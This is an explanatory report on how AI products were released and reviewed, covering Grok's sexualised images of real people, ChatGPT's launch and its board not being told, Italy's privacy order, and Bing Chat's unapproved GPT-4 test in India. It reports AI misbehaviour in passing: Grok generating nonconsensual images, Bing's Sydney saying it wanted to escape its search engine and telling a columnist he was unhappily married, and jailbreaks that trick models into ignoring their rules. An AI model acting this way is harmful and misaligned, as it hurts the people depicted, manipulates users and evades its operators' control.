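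It is hard to say how much those images affected the model. Thiel pointed out that a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult pornography. A longer hosted test would probably not have revealed the illegal images, because testers see a model's output, not its training data. Finding the images required inspecting the data, and by the time Thiel did so, nobody could withdraw the copies of the model already in circulation.

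### Grok: an early beta joined to a social network

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the chatbot Grok in November 2023, calling it "a very early beta product", and later added tools for making and editing images. Grok also had its own account on X, Musk's social network, so a user could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and have the result appear publicly under her post.

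Such requests surged at the end of December 2025, after X made it easier to edit posted pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, used software to help classify them, and scaled up the results. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 given sampling error alone. Errors in judging age could widen that range.

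The *New York Times* gave a lower estimate, that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions. The campaign group did not examine users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of images of invented people or people who had agreed to them. Even the lower estimate amounts to about 200,000 images a day.

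On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image-making through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make images there but did not make the images less harmful. On 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. That restriction seems to have been incomplete. When Reuters reporters later tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had often told it that the person pictured did not consent.

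Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, temporarily blocking Grok within days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later and then ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images. Ireland's data protection authority opened a case in February.

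The European Commission's case, opened on 26 January, is the most directly relevant to release decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X did so for Grok. The company carries out this assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the release, but a regulator can later ask for the assessment and fine a company that never wrote one. The law sets no deadline for finishing such a case.

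### How experts rate staged deployment

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 safety measures, including staged access. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They said how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, then chose the ten they thought would work best together.

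| Risk | Experts who agreed that staged deployment would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 62% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 58% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 51% |

These are majorities, but the experts rated most of the measures favorably. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, staged deployment ranked sixth from the bottom even with 62% agreement. Outside audits before release scored higher for every risk, with 62% to 87% agreement, as did the reporting of safety incidents, with 70% to 91%. When the experts chose ten measures, 41% included staged deployment and 64% included outside audits. Very few considered staged deployment technically infeasible.

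The survey has some limits as evidence. It asked experts whether they thought a measure would work if the law required it, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw them. No law required OpenAI to stage GPT-2's release, and no regulator oversaw it. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, so few are likely to have run a release themselves.

Some of the experts objected that certain harms appear only when a system is in use at full scale. With Grok, for example, much of the damage came from users seeing and copying one another's requests, and from the size of the audience for the results. A few hundred private testers could have shown that Grok would undress people in photographs, which would have been reason enough to stop, but not how many people would ask it to. For harms of that kind, a company also needs a way to hear about incidents after the final stage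 of release and a way to switch the product off.

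## ChatGPT: a demo reviewed as a small step

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after it opened DALL·E 2 to everyone. Unlike DALL·E 2, ChatGPT went straight from a private test to open sign-up, free and with no waiting list. OpenAI's staff saw it as a small addition to models that developers could already use, and they reviewed it as one.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

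*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces the chatbot to early 2022, when a team at OpenAI wanted to make GPT-3 better at producing what users asked for. The team planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Conversation seemed a good setting because people's replies would give the program continual feedback on how well it had done.

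Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that early testers did not take to the chatbot as the company had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for specific professions, but lacked the right data. According to a Forbes passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison (2025)), Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot in autumn 2022 and revived it in November. By then the expert versions had failed to catch on inside the company, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI a popular subject. Brockman told Forbes of the general chatbot, "None of us were that enamored by it."

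Other staff remembered the private test more favourably. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the release. One of them, the researcher Liam Fedus, said the test had made the team confident that people might enjoy the chatbot. John Schulman, a co-founder, said the testers' impressions had been positive. Perhaps the testers liked the chatbot but had little use for it. All these recollections date from after the launch, when the outcome was known.

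OpenAI also seems to have hurried the launch to get ahead of a rival. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours had spread inside OpenAI of a chatbot from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. In November 2022, according to three people who were at OpenAI, its leaders told employees to launch a chatbot within weeks. They were careful to call it a "low-key research preview" and not a product launch. Anthropic did have a chatbot, an early version of Claude, but held it back until March 2023.

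Money may also have been a motive. OpenAI was raising a large funding round at the time, and within two months Microsoft had agreed to invest as much as $10 billion. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) gave a simpler reason, which was to get users' feedback and learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. The service would be free "during the research preview". The post gave no end date for the preview and no limit on the number of users. On the same day, Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release".

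OpenAI could easily have wanted both to learn from users and to reach the public before Anthropic. A few thousand invited users would have provided plenty of feedback, so only the second aim required a public release.

### What the review covered

ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further in three steps. First, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, trainers ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored replies. Finally, the chatbot generated replies, and OpenAI adjusted it to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

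OpenAI had used almost the same method for InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022. Largely for this reason, the staff did nothing very different to prepare ChatGPT for release. They thought the standard they had set for earlier models was high enough. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that they had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use and they knew it was "safe enough". She added that the training had taught the model to refuse many requests.

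Jan Leike, who led the team working on making AI systems do what their users want, described extra red-teaming in which "everybody at OpenAI" and some outside groups tried to break the model. Trusted users also got early access and sent in comments. The testers found unwanted outputs, but Agarwal said GPT-3.5 produced all of them too.

The team's biggest worry was that the model made things up. OpenAI's launch post explains why this was hard to fix. During reinforcement learning, there was no source of truth to check the model's answers against. Training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Imitating human trainers didn't help much either, because they wrote answers based on their own knowledge rather than on what the model had learned. Training a model to copy confident, correct answers about a subject it has learned nothing about partly teaches it to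 sound confident without the relevant knowledge.

So the team settled for comparing ChatGPT with InstructGPT and other available models. Schulman said it would be ready to release as long as it was better on factuality and other safety issues. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit better, and they went ahead. OpenAI published no scores from these evaluations with the launch post. The post did warn users that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, could change its answer when they reworded a question, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. OpenAI also added an automatic filter for some kinds of unsafe content, and said it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

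The reviewers might have caught a serious new fault, but they did not count faults that ChatGPT shared with GPT-3.5 against it, however bad those faults might become in wider use. It is also unclear from the staff's accounts who had to approve the release and whether any of the reviewers could have stopped it. Schulman said only that "we" decided to go ahead.

Agarwal said the remaining risk felt fine for a research preview, which was what ChatGPT was initially meant to be. In the other cases so far, one can only suspect that a label made reviewers more relaxed, but Agarwal, who was involved in this one, came close to saying so.

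### Expected and actual use

Some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduced. Brockman announced that the service had passed 1 million users within five days.

Nobody knows whether the reviewers had a more reliable forecast of use than the office bets. None of the four people Heaven interviewed mentioned an estimate when they described the review. At an event in January 2023, Altman said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". This fits the betting pool quite well, since a tenth of a million users is 100,000. OpenAI would have been unwise to treat even 100,000 users as a small test, given that DALL·E 2 had started with 200 people.

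Outsiders had trouble measuring how many people used ChatGPT. Analysts at the bank UBS used web traffic to estimate that it had 100 million users in January 2023. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), from about the same time, put the number at "5 million-plus". In early March, Heaven wrote of tens of millions, so the Forbes figure was probably too low, but the UBS estimate could also be well off. Later figures come from OpenAI and mostly count weekly users.

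| Date | Users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million |
| January 2023 | About 100 million a month (UBS estimate) |
| About November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million a week |
| July 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| December 2026 | About 1.2 billion a week |

The weekly figures up to October 2025 come from a Korean report, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). The July figure comes from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and the February and December figures come from *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The December audience is about 12,000 times the highest bet.

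OpenAI meant the ChatGPT trial to help it build better models, but the early growth strained the company. Forbes reported that ChatGPT's servers turned users away and once failed for two hours. OpenAI moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training, and for a while delayed work on its next models, including GPT-4.

OpenAI started selling a $20-a-month subscription on 1 February 2023, nine weeks after the launch. The words "Free Research Preview" still appeared under the chat box that summer. Google's office software had also kept its "beta" label after customers began paying for it.

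### "No worse than what is already out"

The staff essentially reasoned that releasing ChatGPT would add little risk, because its individual answers were no more dangerous than those of GPT-3.5, which was already available.

Comparing a new model with what people could already use works well for some risks, such as the risk that the model will let a skilled person do something that was previously impossible. A criminal who wants help writing a program that steals card numbers, and who already has access to GPT-3.5, gains very little from ChatGPT. Schulman said that the two models' raw abilities did not differ substantially on standard tests, and nobody has shown that he was wrong.

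The argument compares the models' answers but leaves out how much each model would be used. Even if ChatGPT was half as likely as GPT-3.5 to do harm in any one conversation, 100 times as many conversations would mean 50 times the total harm. OpenAI's team checked the rate of harm, at least roughly, but apparently didn't check the likely amount of use.

The rate also depends on who is asking and why. Most GPT-3.5 users reached it through products built by programmers, and OpenAI still reviewed those products before they launched. On ChatGPT's first day, according to Kahn, many students used it for homework, a food blogger asked it for a cookie recipe, and a dermatologist asked it medical questions. Someone asking about their own rash probably could not spot a wrong answer the way the dermatologist could.

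This also weakens Agarwal's claim that OpenAI knew GPT-3.5 was safe enough. OpenAI had mostly seen how the model behaved with programmers, in products it had reviewed first. That is decent evidence of how the model would behave with more programmers and in similar products, but much weaker evidence of what would happen once anyone could use it directly.

Even a more accurate model can do more harm if people trust it more. In a made-up example, users act on right and wrong answers equally often. A clumsy model gets 20% of answers wrong and users act on 10% of its answers, so 2% of its answers mislead someone. A more fluent model gets only 10% wrong, but users act on half of its answers, so 5% mislead someone. The team's factuality test would still have passed the second model. OpenAI could have studied before launch whether users did trust ChatGPT more, as Kreps and McCain had studied readers'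 trust in GPT-2.

Schulman said that ChatGPT differed from earlier models in being "more accessible and usable". If so, the comparison left out what was new about the product.

In OpenAI's defense, somebody else would probably have put a simple chat page on top of GPT-3.5 before long, as Adam King had done with GPT-2. But King's page never became one of the most popular services on the internet, and in 2022 anyone building such a page on OpenAI's API would have needed the company's approval. OpenAI could then have asked how many users the builder expected.

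A better reply is that the harms were fairly mild. The worst examples Heaven mentions from the first three months are offensive songs and some malicious code, and Agarwal said users often needed convoluted tricks to get such output from the model. So the reviewers may have reached a reasonable conclusion about GPT-3.5. But the same argument would have supported releasing a much more capable model, as long as a similar one was already on sale to developers. The staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness, since OpenAI judged each size against the one before it. With ChatGPT, the change was in the size and type of audience, and nobody measured it.

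### Who was not told

Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched, according to the passage from The Atlantic. Leike, however, remembers everybody at OpenAI trying to break the model. OpenAI had around 300 staff, so he may have been using "everybody" loosely. People may also have tested a chatbot without knowing that it was about to go public. Leike and Agarwal clearly did know, so OpenAI did not keep the launch from all of its safety staff. But the launch did not require every safety employee's agreement, since some of them were unaware of it.

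The board's case is more serious because the non-profit board then controlled OpenAI and was responsible for keeping it to its mission. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, was a director from 2021 until late 2023 and one of the four who voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. She said in a May 2024 podcast that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

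She repeated this under oath two years later, in a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that she testified to finding out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", but it led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives the same account of how the board found out.

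Business Insider's summary of the same testimony, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, differs slightly. In that account, Toner first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both versions could describe the same day or two, and the company's management didn't tell her in either one.

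Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that the launch happened without any communication with them. She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Neither witness was neutral, since Toner had helped to fire Altman and Zilis has children with Musk, whose lawyers called her. But they had different reasons to criticise Altman, and both said the board was not told about the launch beforehand.

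OpenAI's board included Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Brockman certainly knew about the launch, because he described to Kahn his doubts about whether it would work. Toner and Zilis describe a launch that the executives on the board knew about and the outside directors did not. Outside directors are the ones a company most needs to tell, because they are supposed to oversee the executives.

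OpenAI has not denied this. In 2024, *The Economist* published a reply from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner and her colleagues dismissed Altman. In an excerpt quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". In Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to a separate statement in which Taylor expressed disappointment that Toner kept returning to these issues and pointed to an independent review of Altman's dismissal.

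Taylor and Summers reused the reviewers' argument to explain why management need not have told the board. If the model is old, the launch is minor, and directors don't expect to hear about minor launches. This reasonably describes how things looked on 29 November, but it is a weaker explanation of why the outside directors had to find out for themselves afterwards, when the launch was plainly not minor.

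The board probably would not have stopped the launch if it had known, since even enthusiasts expected little of ChatGPT. An outside director might usefully have asked what the company would do if ten times as many people turned up as expected. But boards can't examine every demo, and a rule requiring management to report each new model would not have covered ChatGPT, because it wasn't really a new model. The rule would have had to cover new audiences as well.

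Altman also testified at the trial. In an answer about his dismissal in general, he said he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The trial did not resolve any questions about the launch. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

### The argument over iterative deployment

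OpenAI's launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems. The company had used lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code, to make ChatGPT safer. It asked users to report bad answers, and offered up to $500 in credits for its software through a feedback contest. It was especially interested in harmful answers that came up when nobody was trying to provoke them.

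Leike defended the policy to Heaven with the usual argument that some problems appear only in real use. Toner, who criticized how OpenAI carried it out, testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If she is right, a longer laboratory review might have found few other problems.

Altman also argued, in a February 2023 essay, that gradual releases are better than a sudden jump to very powerful AI because they give the public, governments and other institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it. ChatGPT started that process for a great many people. Within weeks, teachers, doctors and politicians who had never heard of GPT-3 had tried a language model for themselves. A report or conference probably could not have taught so many people so quickly.

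OpenAI learned things from ChatGPT's public release that it could not have learned otherwise. It updated ChatGPT several times in the first three months. Its staff collected the worst examples that users had found, many of them jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and added them to the training data. They also had one chatbot attack another and trained the second on the attacks that succeeded.

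Yet Leike and Agarwal had known about the jailbreak problem before the launch, and both said that the jailbreaks had not surprised them. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known issues "bubble up and become critical". This had some benefit, since companies tend to fix what their customers complain about, but it means that the urgency came partly from the public when it could have come from the company. But Schulman had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and admitted that OpenAI might have collected its training data differently had it known.

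A smaller launch would probably have revealed most of this. If OpenAI had admitted 100,000 people, the highest bet in the pool, and each had held ten conversations, there would have been a million conversations. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have appeared about ten times, and the chance of it never appearing would have been less than one in 20,000. OpenAI would have needed a way to notice those ten cases, but it needed that in the actual launch too.

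If OpenAI had been right to expect no more than 100,000 people, such a limit, set at 200,000, would never have turned anyone away. It would have mattered only if the forecast was badly wrong, which is when a company most needs time to reassess. ChatGPT ended up with a limit of sorts anyway because its servers were full, but that limit depended on the number of machines, not on any safety check.

A limited launch does have drawbacks. The company decides who gets access, people get annoyed, and some effects appear only when nearly everyone can use a product. Schools could not have learned how to cope with AI-written homework from 100,000 scattered users. So on Altman's second argument, a big launch has real advantages over a small one. But ChatGPT's launch was gradual only in the sense that the models improved gradually. The audience grew from mostly programmers to about 100 million people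 in two months, if UBS's estimate was roughly right.

Learning from users also requires monitoring what they do, and OpenAI was badly prepared for that. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's tool for monitoring traffic was only months old at launch and still being developed. It failed repeatedly as use grew, so the release's success made its stated purpose of learning from users harder to achieve. Even when the tool worked, employees struggled to see in detail what people were doing. Before the launch, some employees had been uncomfortable about rushing out a chatbot for reasons like these, while others thought the model had been tested enough.

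OpenAI's critics worried most about the effect on competitors. Heaven wrote that ChatGPT had set off "yet another gold rush" around language models, and Google's hurried response is the best-known example. A policy meant to give society more time can leave it with less if it makes every other company move faster. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on this point. Anthropic had held back Claude, and the paper treated this as a costly sign that it wanted to avoid a race. According to Hetzner, the paper enraged Altman.

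How much this matters depends on what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. If Anthropic or someone else had been about to launch a similar chatbot, OpenAI brought the race forward by a few months at most. We now know that Anthropic was holding off on a launch, although it might not have done so forever. OpenAI's leaders didn't know that, and the two companies had no reliable way to promise each other to go slowly.

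Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley drew a broader conclusion in 2024, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". ChatGPT's launch fits this only in part. In November 2022 hardly anyone at OpenAI expected the chatbot to make money, and low expectations probably weakened the review more than profit incentives did. Those incentives became much stronger once ChatGPT was the company's most valuable product.

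### The data leak and Italy's order

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The fault was in an open-source program that helped ChatGPT fetch stored user information quickly. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in a shared connection, and the next person to use that connection might receive it. A server change OpenAI made that morning caused many more cancellations.

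The company said the fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email and billing addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but no full card numbers.

The November review could not have found this leak. Red-teamers and trusted testers had examined what the model wrote, and the standard of "no worse than GPT-3.5" applied only to the model. The leak came from what OpenAI had built around GPT-3.5 to turn it into a popular service, such as accounts, saved conversations and subscriptions.

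Ten days later, on 30 March, four months after the launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited the leak, but also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about real people, which raised a problem under European rules on accuracy. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the company did not check their age.

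After the Garante used its powers over data processing, OpenAI blocked access from Italy overnight to ChatGPT, which had millions of users. OpenAI had no office in the European Union at the time, so any national authority could act against it without waiting for the others. The officials who received complaints about Gmail in 2004 had similar powers in their own countries.

In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return to Italy. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, including data on people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let people object to this use and ask it to correct or delete false information. It had to change its legal basis for training from its contract with users to their consent or its own "legitimate interest". It also had to ask users' ages. OpenAI had until 30 April for most of these steps, and longer to introduce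 a proper age-checking system and run a publicity campaign.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI had added the notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a screen on which Italian users confirmed that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct the model's false statements about people, so it offered to delete the information instead. The Garante welcomed the changes and continued its investigation.

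Some of these conditions were easy to satisfy. For example, a child can click a button to claim to be 18. Others gave people rights that OpenAI had not offered at launch, and these could benefit anyone whose personal details were in the training data, even if they had never signed up. People who wrote to Gmail addresses in 2004 were in a similar position but got no comparable rights.

The Garante, a privacy authority, could examine only how ChatGPT handled personal data. It had no power to assess whether the medical advice was sound, whether the red-teaming had been thorough or whether OpenAI should have started with fewer users. In the spring of 2023, no European regulator was responsible for assessing such questions for chatbots in general. The Garante acted first because it already had a law to apply.

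### The fine and the appeal

In December 2024, after completing its investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 leak, and had not provided for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites to explain how ChatGPT uses data.

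OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said it would appeal. It said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question. That may well be true, but revenue is a poor measure of the preview's reach because OpenAI had mostly given the product away.

By then OpenAI had set up its European base in Dublin, so the Garante passed its file to the Irish data protection authority, which now leads on any continuing violations. A company that launches from outside the EU can face the authorities of all 27 member countries at once, but it can reduce that to one main regulator by opening an office in the EU.

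In March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, a court in Rome annulled the fine. ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users the month before.

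## Bing Chat and the safety board that was bypassed

Microsoft released Bing Chat to the public in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. It ran on GPT-4, a more powerful model than ChatGPT's. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that had to approve such models before release. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on members of the public in India without the committee's approval. A member of OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety board, found out about the test by chance.

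### Tay, 2016

Microsoft had already had a chatbot fail in public. In March 2016 it launched Tay, which talked to people on Twitter, and took it offline less than 24 hours later. By then, Tay was using a racist slur and had called feminism a "cancer" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the one that a group of users exploited. He argued that developers had to test AI systems with many people, often in public, because nobody could predict every misuse. OpenAI later defended iterative deployment on much the same grounds, but the argument only works if someone at the company hears about what goes wrong.

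In 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Matsakis that "past learnings" had shaped the company's approach, in particular its principles for responsible AI.

### How the safety board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's process in 2021, before any law required one. They agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needs a review before its first release or before a company builds it into a product.

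For each review, staff at both companies prepare documents on how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The documents cover red-teaming and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. Reviewers also examine the model's capabilities. Microsoft then separately reviews each product that uses the model, because a product can have safeguards that the model lacks.

This design was better than the review of ChatGPT in at least one way, because it checked the model and the product separately. However, ChatGPT would not have met the capability threshold that triggered a review, since its audience changed much more than its model. Someone also has to notice that a model has crossed the threshold and tell the safety board.

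Microsoft said the safety board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but did not say when. It also did not explain who sat on the board, what happened when the two companies disagreed, or whether a refusal would stop a release.

### Sydney in India

In late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India, using models that predated GPT-4. In 2022, it also tested an early version of GPT-4 there through its Bing search engine.

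On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude. According to Matsakis, it had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her she was wasting her time and energy. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

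The complaints don't seem to have reached the people in charge. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Matsakis excuses executives for not reading a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots often go wrong when users provoke them. She may be too lenient about the posts, because companies run such tests largely to collect complaints, and the staff who handled complaints in this one had apparently never heard of the product.

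The November complaint is good evidence that Microsoft had been warned. But Microsoft had used more than one model for Sydney, and the complaint alone does not show which one wrote the insult, so it is poor evidence about the safety board.

### The February preview

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 too early. According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. OpenAI could only advise, and Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February as a preview with a waiting list.

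By then, Microsoft had tested the model with OpenAI, and a team of experts from several fields had then red-teamed the Bing product over many rounds. Other testers had used it as ordinary people might, to look for problems that arise without malice. Microsoft had also developed ways to measure how often the chatbot gave harmful answers, made unsupported claims or fell for jailbreaks. Brad Smith, the company's president, said much of this work had no precedent.

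Within days, users were publishing hostile and bizarre conversations with the chatbot. In the best known, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also said that it loved him and, as Fortune (2023) reported, that he was "not happily married".

Long conversations were a large part of the problem. A chatbot produces each reply by continuing all the text so far. At the start, much of that text is the company's hidden instructions about tone and behaviour. After dozens of messages, the instructions are a small part of it, and most of the rest is the conversation itself. One strange reply then makes another more likely. Microsoft calls this "conversational drift".

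On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty per day, a turn being one message and its reply. This was a crude fix because it also interrupted long, useful conversations. But Microsoft could apply it to everyone at once, and it ended conversations before the chatbot could drift very far.

Microsoft's testers could have found this problem before the launch, but only by having long conversations with the chatbot. Perhaps they mostly asked it the kinds of questions people ask a search engine. That would have been sensible for a search engine, but people also wanted to chat with this one.

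The preview did limit the damage, because Microsoft found the fault while it was still restricting access with a waiting list. It opened the preview to everyone in May. The Decoder pointed out contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's published principles, but also considered the view that AI models can only benefit society if companies develop them together with society. On that view, Microsoft might have been right to involve the public early. This defence is harder to make for the test in India, because Microsoft missed the complaints from it.

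### Six months of testing for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March 2023, five weeks after the Bing preview began. The company had spent six months making the model safer, and more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security had tried to make it misbehave. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model. For example, it collected extra training data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. It published the results in a system card, a document like GPT-2's model card.

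Microsoft (2023) confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on GPT-4 since its launch. Some of the public had therefore been using a version of the model for five weeks before OpenAI published its tests, and some people in India had been using it for longer.

The contrast makes Microsoft look slightly worse than it should. Bing Chat benefited from some of the joint testing, and it isn't clear how much of OpenAI's safety training had reached the version in Bing. OpenAI's experts were also worried about different dangers, and six months of questions about weapons and hacking might not have revealed that the chatbot would try to break up a marriage. Still, a review "before first release" is only useful if the companies agree on which release is the first. GPT-4's first release was the test in India, which came before the Bing preview in February and OpenAI's launch in March.

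### How the India test came out

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the safety board's approval. He had learned this from others at the company. He also said that the board heard about the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

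Microsoft at first denied the claim, telling the newspaper that the tests in India had not used any of OpenAI's models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the launch in early 2023. It later confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's prior review. Because Microsoft has admitted this, it is the best-established fact in the affair. The reference to a "predecessor" is odd, since Microsoft had said in 2023 that the safety board's process dated from 2021.

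Later reporting dealt mainly with who knew about the breach. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an account of the events before Altman's dismissal. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2025), Altman and Brockman did not mention the breach during a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors, and one of the independent directors learned of it afterwards in a hallway conversation. Windows Central, reporting on the same account, adds that an employee told the director.

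The New Yorker returned to the story in April 2026 with an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. They found that users in India did not know they were talking to GPT-4 and that OpenAI had advised against the test.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the investigation, quotes the magazine's account of the meeting. The employee asked the director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored". The magazine calls the model "an early version of ChatGPT" in that passage, which is imprecise because it was an early GPT-4.

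If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft is mainly to blame for running it, and Altman for not telling the directors. A safety board with more power might have prevented the test, but it could not have made Altman tell the directors about it.

The test's harm is harder to judge. The known complaints are about rudeness, and probably few people took part. Mowshowitz argues that the test had permanent effects because text about Sydney entered the training data for later models. This argument seems to fit the February preview better, since it produced far more published conversations than a few posts on a support forum.

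### Three features of GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, according to TBPN Digest, Altman said that the safety board had approved three "controversial enhancements" to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one of them.

This is reporting, not sworn evidence, and the digest summarizes someone else's work. It fits Toner's statement in a May 2024 podcast interview, quoted by Fortune (2024), that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She was also not under oath, and she had voted to dismiss him.

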